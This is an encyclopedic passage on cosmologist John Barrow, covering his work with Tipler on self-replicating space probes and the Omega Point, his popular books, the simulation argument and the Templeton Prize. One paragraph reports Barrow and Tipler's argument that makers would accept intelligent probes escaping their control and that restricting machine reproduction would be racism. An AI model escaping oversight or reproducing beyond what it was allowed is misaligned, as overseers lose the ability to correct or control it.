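Barrow and Tipler expected intelligent species to disperse, as all living things do. Their probe would travel at about 90 kilometres per second, which they thought chemical rockets could reach by swinging past Jupiter and the Sun. At that speed, crossing five light years, a typical distance between stars, would take about 17,000 years. On arrival, the probe would mine asteroids, build several copies of itself and send them to the next stars. It might also build a human colony, growing the first inhabitants from genetic information in its memory. Hallberg pointed out that nobody had built a machine that could fully reproduce itself, and that ordinary electronics might not be enough.

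The plan also relied on continued economic growth. Barrow and Tipler estimated that $30 billion, about the cost of the Apollo programme, would pay for three probes, enough to guard against failures. For 150 years, the price of raw materials relative to wages had fallen by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 50 years, which means wages grew about 2% a year faster than prices. Over 800 years, 2% annual growth multiplies purchasing power by about 7.6 million, so $30 billion would feel like $4,000. Barrow and Tipler compared this to the price of a home computer, and Hallberg compared it to the price of a used car.

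The result depends heavily on the growth rate. At 1% a year, paying for the same launch after 800 years would still feel like spending $10 million. Barrow and Tipler also extended the trend more than five times as far into the future as anyone had observed it in the past.

### Machines as persons and heirs

Barrow and Tipler counted these probes as living, and as people if they were intelligent enough. Their standard was the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a human and a computer and tries to tell which is which. They expected computers to pass it before long. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that, after five-minute conversations, interrogators took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. Passing the test does not answer the objections Hallberg cites from the philosophers John Searle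 and Hubert Dreyfus. Searle argued that a simulation of thought is not thought, and Dreyfus argued that human consciousness requires a human body and culture.

Barrow and Tipler were sure that *Homo sapiens* would eventually die out, because the universe would become too cold or too hot. They hoped that civilisation and human values would survive in intelligent machines, which "may be our ultimate heirs, our ultimate descendants". Life today would then matter on a cosmic scale because of what its successors might do. In *The Final Anthropic Principle*, the philosopher Rem Edwards objects that this view treats present lives as mere means to an end billions of years away.

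They also discussed losing control of the machines. No copying process is perfect, so a probe might accidentally omit the program that kept its offspring obedient, and the copy would go "into business for itself". Barrow and Tipler suggested that engineers could make the control program so integral to the probe that a copy without it could not reproduce. Alternatively, the species could make the probes less intelligent than itself and use them to found colonies, whose inhabitants could destroy any that escaped control. But they thought the makers would most likely not mind losing control. In their view, civilisations would recognise intelligent machines as fellow beings with a right to freedom as they became less racist, and restricting the machines' reproduction would be a form of racism.

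Some people feared that a machine more intelligent than humans would rule them. Barrow and Tipler replied with the economic theory of comparative advantage, according to which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. They also warned that it would be unwise to attack intelligent robots or try to enslave them. But the theory describes voluntary trade and does not show that the stronger party would choose to trade.

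### Life in a collapsing universe

Barrow and Tipler counted life as lasting forever only if it processed an infinite amount of information and stored an ever-growing amount. A computer with a fixed memory could run forever, but it would eventually start repeating the same computations.

Some theories of particle physics predict that protons decay, which would eventually destroy all atoms, so life would have to stop relying on molecular matter. Barrow and Tipler suggested storing information in positronium, a pairing of an electron with its antiparticle, the positron. The pair would represent a 1 if both particles spun in the same direction and a 0 if they spun in opposite directions. They expected protons to decay after 10³¹ to 10³³ years. Experimenters have not yet seen a proton decay, and for some forms of decay they have shown that the minimum lifetime is above 10³⁴ years.

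For energy, Barrow and Tipler turned to the Mixmaster universe. They assumed that the universe would stop expanding and collapse, and that it would do so unevenly. This unevenness is called shear. It makes radiation hotter in some directions than in others, and an engine can run on the difference. If t is the time left before the end, distances shrink on average as t^(1/3), the available energy E grows as 1/t, and the temperature T grows as t^(−1/3). Processing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to T. The number of bits processed is therefore proportional to

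∫ (1/T)(dE/dt) dt ∝ ∫ t^(1/3) t^(−2) dt ∝ t^(−2/3)

leaving aside signs. As t approaches zero, this grows without limit. Energy becomes more expensive to use as the universe heats up, but the supply grows even faster.

Barrow and Tipler argued that beings living near the end of the universe would experience endless time, although an ordinary clock would measure only a finite amount. They measured experienced time by the number of thoughts, which could be infinite. A Mixmaster universe also goes through infinitely many oscillations before it ends, and each could serve as a tick of a clock. They acknowledged that quantum effects on gravity might stop the oscillations early, in which case the argument would fail.

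All parts of the universe would also have to remain in contact. Barrow and Tipler proposed that life would steer the collapse by applying small forces at the right moments, so that signals could cross the universe in every direction. The universe would then end in a single point, the Omega Point, where life would control all matter and store infinite information. They took the term from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who had described evolution as moving towards a final union with God.

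Gardner renamed the final principle the "completely ridiculous anthropic principle", or CRAP. Hallberg was kinder but thought nobody would accept the scheme on the evidence, and suspected that Barrow and Tipler wanted to rescue Teilhard's vision by correcting its science. The argument's length is itself a weakness. If each of the nine inferences independently had an even chance of being right, the chance that all nine were right would be only about 1 in 500.

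### The accelerating expansion

In 1998 two teams observing exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a positive cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space that pushes galaxies apart. Barrow and Tipler had already concluded that "indefinite survival is ruled out" in an ever-expanding universe with such a constant. Distant galaxies pass beyond a horizon from which no signal can return, leaving each civilisation with a limited region and supply of energy. Tipler had written in The New York Review of Books that the final anthropic principle predicts a closed universe ending in a single point, and the acceleration counts heavily against that prediction.

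More recent data have made the distant future less certain. In 2025 the DESI collaboration combined its map of galaxies with observations of the microwave background and supernovae, and found signs that dark energy has been weakening. The evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard errors, depending on which set of supernovae they used. If dark energy merely faded away, a flat universe would still expand forever. It would collapse only if dark energy became negative and started pulling space together.

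### Tipler's theology and Barrow's later work

In their joint book, Barrow and Tipler do not identify the Omega Point with God. They remark only, in the last footnote, that a modern theologian "might wish to say" that life there is omnipotent, omnipresent and omniscient. Tipler alone signed the 1986 letter to The New York Review of Books, to which Gardner replied only "I'm speechless." In the letter, Tipler claimed that the theory threatened to end the divorce between science and religion.

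Tipler went much further in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), where, as Edwards recounts, he identified the Omega Point with God and predicted that it would raise the dead as computer emulations. According to *Colonising the Galaxies*, a critique by the philosopher Graham Oppy, some people wondered whether the theory was an elaborate joke. In *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), Tipler still maintained that artificial intelligences and human "downloads" would be the ones to colonise space.

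Barrow did not follow Tipler into theology. In the introduction to their 1986 book, they had warned that scientists like to explore ideas that contradict one another, and that it would be "unwise" to infer their own opinions from what they wrote. Barrow returned to the future of intelligence in 2003, in a paper with the mathematician Sigbjørn Hervik called "Indefinite information processing in ever-expanding universes". They showed that civilisations in some uneven universes could process information forever without a final collapse, by using temperature differences that gravitational waves create. The result holds only if there is no cosmological constant.

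He also kept using the weak principle, and in 2002 he applied it to his theory of a varying α, in which only an accelerating expansion keeps α from rising too high for life. In 1986 Barrow and Tipler had found that a positive cosmological constant would eventually end life, but in this theory it could help make life possible.

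## Popular books, lectures, mathematics education and the Templeton Prize

Barrow published his first popular book three years before the book he wrote with Tipler, and from then on he wrote more than one every two years. By 2008 his popular books had been translated into 28 languages. Ellis sees the books and the research papers as part of a single attempt to explain why the universe is the way it is.

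### The questions behind the books

*The Left Hand of Creation* (1983), written with Joseph Silk, is about how the universe began and changed as it expanded. Barrow's *The World Within the World* (1988) is about the laws of nature and how people came to believe in them. In 1989, aged 36, he became the youngest person to give the Gifford Lectures, a Scottish series on what reason and nature can reveal about God. According to the Gifford Lectures archive, he shared Glasgow's centenary series with five others, including the biologist Richard Dawkins.

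Those lectures became *Theories of Everything* (1991). Physicists use the term for a single set of laws that would cover every force and particle. Barrow argued that we need such a theory to understand the universe but that it would not be enough, because simple laws can have complicated outcomes. For example, a pencil balanced on its point must fall in some direction, but the law of gravity favours none, so nobody can work out which from the law alone. Much about our universe may have come about in the same way. In *Impossibility* (1998) he extended the argument to the limits of knowledge. Astronomers can see only the regions whose light has had time to reach us, for example, so they cannot find out whether the whole universe is infinite by building better telescopes.

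*The Constants of Nature* (2002) covers the subject of his own research. In a review for Times Higher Education, *Why we should fear vast change* (2003), the physicist Julian Barbour picks out Barrow's account of George Johnstone Stoney and Max Planck, who wanted units of measurement that owed nothing to human feet or thumbs. Planck built his from the constants themselves. His unit of length is

√(ħG/c³) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres

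which is far smaller than anything physicists can observe. Barbour thought that only Dawkins and Paul Davies, among working British scientists, had done more to bring science to the public. He also joked that Barrow, by looking for changes in α, was trying to make his own title obsolete. Later measurements have left the title safe.

*The Book of Nothing* (2000) is about zero, the void and the vacuum in physics. Its counterpart, *The Infinite Book* (2005), covers infinity in mathematics, science and theology.

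### A scale of civilisations

In 1964 the Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by the energy they control. According to Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021), his Type I had the energy available to humanity that year, Type II the output of a star like the Sun, and Type III the output of a galaxy. Later writers raised Type I to the scale of a planet. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts this planetary Type I at about 10¹⁶ watts and Type II at about 10²⁶ watts.

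Barrow proposed a reverse scale that ranks civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate. He apparently introduced it in *Impossibility*. According to the Kardashev Scale Wiki, a fan site, his reason was that humans have found it cheaper to extend their control to smaller things than to larger ones. The sizes in the table are approximate and are not part of his definitions.

| Type | What the civilisation can manipulate | Size in metres |
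|---|---|---|
| I-minus | Objects of about its members' own size, as in building and mining | 1 |
| II-minus | Genes, and so the development of living things | 10⁻⁸ |
| III-minus | Molecules and the bonds within them | 10⁻⁹ |
| IV-minus | Individual atoms | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| V-minus | Atomic nuclei | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| VI-minus | Elementary particles, such as quarks and electrons | below 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Omega-minus | The structure of space and time | perhaps 10⁻³⁵ |

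Humans have done much better on Barrow's scale than on Kardashev's. They use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, roughly a five-hundredth of what Kardashev's planetary Type I requires. But they can edit genes, and in 1989 physicists at IBM arranged individual atoms to spell the company's name. Nuclear reactors split large numbers of nuclei, though nobody can yet build structures out of nuclei.

Civilisations need not climb the scale in sequence, since chemists learned to make and break molecular bonds long before biologists could alter genes. The steps are also very uneven. Types III and IV differ in size by a factor of about ten, while the last step covers some 17 powers of ten, and no known technology suggests a way to take it.

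Both scales apply to computing. Sharma estimates how much AI-grade computation a civilisation could sustain, based on its power supply, the share of that power used for computing, and the number of operations per joule. A thousandfold gain in efficiency raises the estimate as much as a thousandfold gain in power, and engineers have achieved much of their efficiency gain by making components smaller.

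Barrow's scale also affects the search for other civilisations. In 1986 he and Tipler had assumed that intelligent species spread through space, but a species that gained more by working on smaller things would have less reason to do so. The philosopher Clément Vidal uses both scales to decide where to look, and suggests that very old civilisations might draw energy from black holes or pairs of neutron stars. According to Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2023), no one knows whether a civilisation at the Omega level would produce anything on a celestial scale for astronomers to notice.

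### The simulated universe

Barrow also asked whether our universe might be the work of a more advanced civilisation. In the essay *Living in a Simulated Universe*, he argued that civilisations only a little more advanced than ours will be able to simulate universes containing conscious beings. Simulated universes would soon outnumber real ones, so any thinking being would probably be in a simulation. He took this inference from Nick Bostrom, who had concluded more cautiously in 2003 that one of three things must be true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost all those that can run them choose not to, or we almost certainly live in one.

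Barrow then considered what scientists inside a simulation might notice. His argument has four steps:

1. Simulators take shortcuts. When Disney animators show light reflecting off a lake, they use rules of thumb, because calculating it from quantum theory would take a stupendous amount of computing power. The result looks right as long as nobody looks too closely.
2. Even careful simulators do not know the laws of nature completely. Their simulation runs smoothly for a long time, but small errors build up and would eventually stop it.
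3. The simulators therefore issue patches, as software companies do, adding what they have learned since they started. The patched laws do not quite agree with one another, so experiments sometimes give puzzling results. Astronomers might find that the constants are slowly changing.
4. The simulators probably also use error-correcting codes, which work like the mechanism that repairs copying mistakes in our genes. Each correction would look from the inside like a sudden break in the laws of nature.

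Barrow concluded that the inhabitants should expect occasional glitches and small drifts in the constants. He cited the 2001 quasar paper he wrote with Webb as an example of a drift. The published version (2007) also cites a report that the proton-to-electron mass ratio had changed. More sensitive measurements have since failed to confirm that change.

A drift in a physical constant would not by itself show that we live in a simulation, because an ordinary physical law could also cause it. Barrow had already published such a law, his theory of a varying fine-structure constant (α), which also predicts that different materials fall at slightly different rates. There is no particular reason to expect a simulator's patch to one constant to have that effect, so finding both the drift and the different rates of fall would point to new physics.

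Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, makes the comparison more exact. If S is a flawed simulation, L is a new law and D is the drift that astronomers observe, then

P(S|D)/P(L|D) = P(S)/P(L) × P(D|S)/P(D|L)

The last fraction favours whichever explanation made the drift more likely. Suppose astronomers can distinguish 100 possible histories of α and the law predicts only one. Careless simulators could have produced any of the 100, so each has a probability of 1% under S. If astronomers observe the predicted history, the evidence favours the law by 100 to 1.

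An irregular drift would be better evidence of a glitch. But physicists could show only that it fitted no known law, and they would first have to rule out faulty instruments, the likely cause of the quasar shift. Steady constants would be only weak evidence against a simulation, since competent simulators might leave no trace. Simulators could even program Barrow's law into their universe. His essay describes what a badly made simulation might look like but gives no way to tell whether we are in one.

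Barrow raised a more basic difficulty in *The infinite book* (2005). If most worlds are simulated and their laws can be illusions, their inhabitants have no reliable knowledge, and so no good reason to trust the physics that made such simulations seem possible. Davies regarded this as a reason to reject the idea that all possible universes exist.

The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people who might be simulated should live for today and be entertaining, so that the simulators keep them running. Barrow replied that the best way to live depends on what the simulators value, and that if they had a noble purpose, a martyr for a good cause might have the best chance of being simulated again.

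### *Infinities*

Barrow also wrote *Infinities*, a play about infinity. Luca Ronconi directed it in Milan in 2002, in Italian, and it ran for two seasons. It also had a Spanish production in Valencia. The play has five parts and is more about ideas than characters. In one part, elderly people consider how living forever would affect their religion, their society and themselves.

Another part stages "The Library of Babel", a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a library that holds every possible book. The audience wandered through mirrored corridors full of identical characters. Each of Borges's books has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters to a line, or 1,312,000 characters in all. With 25 symbols, there are 25^1,312,000 different books. That number is enormous but finite, so an infinite library would have to contain duplicates. If a region of space can likewise be arranged in only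 finitely many ways, an infinite universe must contain repetitions, and perhaps copies of us.

The play won the Premi Ubu as the best in Italian theatre in 2002 and the Italgas Prize in 2003. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, who reviewed it for *The Guardian*, thought it was closer to installation art than to the drawing-room dramas of London's West End.

### Gresham College and everyday mathematics

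Barrow was Professor of Astronomy from 2003 to 2007, and then Professor of Geometry, at Gresham College, which has given free public lectures in London since 1597. His geometry lectures applied mathematics to familiar subjects, including how to pack cases efficiently, rig an election and win bets on horses.

Barrow collected everyday mathematical problems in *100 Essential Things You Didn't Know You Didn't Know* (2008) and later did the same for sport and the arts. A problem of this kind is how to guarantee a profit on a horse race when the bookmaker is careless. At odds of a to 1, a winning £1 bet returns a + 1 pounds, including the stake. If the values of 1/(a + 1) for all the horses add up to less than 1, the bettor can profit whichever horse wins. In a race between three horses at 3 to 1, 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, the total is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/3, or about 0.83. Bets of £30, £30 and £40 cost £100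 and return £120 in every case. Bookmakers normally set their odds so that the total is above 1.

Sources disagree about whether Barrow left the geometry chair in 2011 or 2012. Gresham College's *Professor John D Barrow FRS* and Coles both give 2012. The curriculum vitae at Academia Europaea gives 2011, and Plus' *Gresham College* (2008), which announced his appointment, gave the term as 2008 to 2011. He may have stayed an extra year, and the college's own record is more reliable.

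Barrow was the second person to hold two Gresham chairs. The first was Lawrence Rooke, a founding member of the Royal Society, who became Professor of Astronomy in 1652 and moved to geometry in 1657. This probably explains why Gresham College dates Rooke's holding both chairs to 1652 and the University of Cambridge dates it to 1657. Coles calls Barrow the only person to have held both "since 1642", which looks like a mistake.

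Barrow also lectured at Windsor Castle, the Vatican and the Venice Film Festival. According to Magueijo and Webb, he spoke to the British cabinet about chaos theory at Margaret Thatcher's request. In 2008 the Royal Society gave him its Michael Faraday Prize for communicating science to UK audiences. Coles, who thought him rather shy, recalls that he was a regular radio guest but always refused to appear on television because he did not want to become a celebrity.

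### The Millennium Mathematics Project

Barrow directed the Millennium Mathematics Project from its start in 1999. The project helps people aged 5 to 19 understand mathematics and its uses, and also serves teachers and the general public. Its staff work with schools and publish free material online, including *Plus*, a magazine for general readers for which Barrow wrote a column called "Outer space".

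According to the University of Cambridge obituary, the project eventually worked with thousands of pupils and teachers each year and reached millions more people online. Magueijo and Webb credit it with reaching over 1.5 million schoolchildren, parents and teachers in the UK, and mention a collaboration with the BBC. These figures do not measure how much mathematics people learned.

The project won a Queen's Anniversary Prize, a national award for universities and colleges. Some accounts date the prize to 2005 and others to 2006, probably because it was announced in one year and presented in the next. For the London 2012 Olympic and Paralympic Games, the project produced teaching material on the mathematics of sport. The Cambridge obituary attributes this work to Barrow's interest in the subject. Heap, in an obituary for the International Society for Science and Religion, attributes it to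 Barrow's book on mathematics and sport, which is less likely because the book came out only in 2012.

During the Covid-19 pandemic the project helped families who were teaching children at home. It has continued since Barrow's death, and in 2026 it still included *Plus*.

### The Templeton Prize

The investor John Templeton founded his prize in 1972 to encourage progress in spiritual knowledge, and insisted that it always be worth more than a Nobel Prize. Early winners included Mother Teresa and the evangelist Billy Graham, but by 2006, when Barrow won, most of the recent winners had been scientists. He received £795,000, about $1.4 million, for writings on "the relationship between life and the universe, and the nature of human understanding". The theologian Thomas Torrance had nominated him.

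At the news conference in New York on 15 March 2006, Barrow described an evening visit to St Mark's Basilica in Venice. He had sat in darkness until hidden lights slowly revealed a ceiling covered in gold mosaic. The craftsmen who made it over centuries had worked by candles and oil lamps, and none of them ever saw the whole ceiling. He thought the people who built our scientific and religious pictures of the universe had been in the same position.

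He also argued that the human mind does not simply impose order on the universe. If it did, we would best understand the everyday things that natural selection prepared us for. But our most precise knowledge is of electrons and light, and of a pair of stars more than 3,000 light years away, while human societies remain hard to understand. This is a good argument that the order is real, but it doesn't establish where the order came from.

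Barrow then compared religion with physics, where Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but Newton's survives as an approximation for slow motions and weak gravity. He suggested that religious ideas may likewise be part of the truth but not all of it. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because physicists can derive Newton's equations from Einstein's and calculate how far the two differ, while theologians have no comparable way to check an approximation.

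Several scientists objected to the prize. The physicist Mark Trodden admired Barrow's research but called his acceptance of the prize "unfortunate" in *and They're Creeping Up on Us* (2006). He was mainly concerned that a winner's name becomes tied to the Templeton Foundation's aims and gives credibility to ideas that are not scientific. The astronomer Arlin Crotts told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Briton wins Templeton Prize*, that cosmologists were learning a lot without worrying about religion and should keep it out of the discussion.

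The science writer John Horgan, who had himself accepted a Templeton journalism fellowship, raised a different objection. At lectures for the fellows in 2005, Barrow had argued that the laws of physics seem fine-tuned to allow human beings. In *The Templeton Foundation*, Horgan (2006) called this "the physics version of intelligent design", a reference to the claim that living things are too complex to have evolved without a designer. Dawkins also challenged Barrow at the lectures. According to *Physicists vs. biologists* (Khan, 2006), Barrow laughed and told Dawkins that he was "not really a scientist" but a biologist.

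Horgan's comparison is unfair to Barrow in one respect. Intelligent design holds that a designer intervenes where science supposedly fails, whereas Barrow told The Christian Science Monitor that he did not believe God "tinkers and arranges things here and there". He also told Feder (2006), in *Cosmologist wins religion prize*, that "one doesn't want to turn science into a religious quest". But Barrow's moderate views do not resolve Trodden's complaint about how the foundation could use a respected scientist's name.

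The prize still often rewards scientists. In April 2026 it went to the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, with whom Barrow had co-edited two books.

### Barrow's religious views

Coles describes Barrow as a committed Christian and regular churchgoer who was open about his beliefs. He belonged to the United Reformed Church, a British Protestant denomination, and still attended church weekly in 2006. Magueijo and Webb remember that he badly wanted to know whether the laws of nature are fixed or arise as the universe evolves. They write that if he saw anything religious in that question, he never told either of them.

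These accounts are compatible, since he could have attended church openly without discussing it with his co-authors. The Christian Science Monitor's reporter found him uncomfortable talking about his own faith and much happier discussing how science and religion relate. He thought the Bible was not meant to explain the physical origin of the Earth, just as a physics textbook is not meant to teach people how to behave. He saw God's role as sustaining the universe as a whole, and he said that physicists who looked for "the hand of God" looked for it in the laws of nature.
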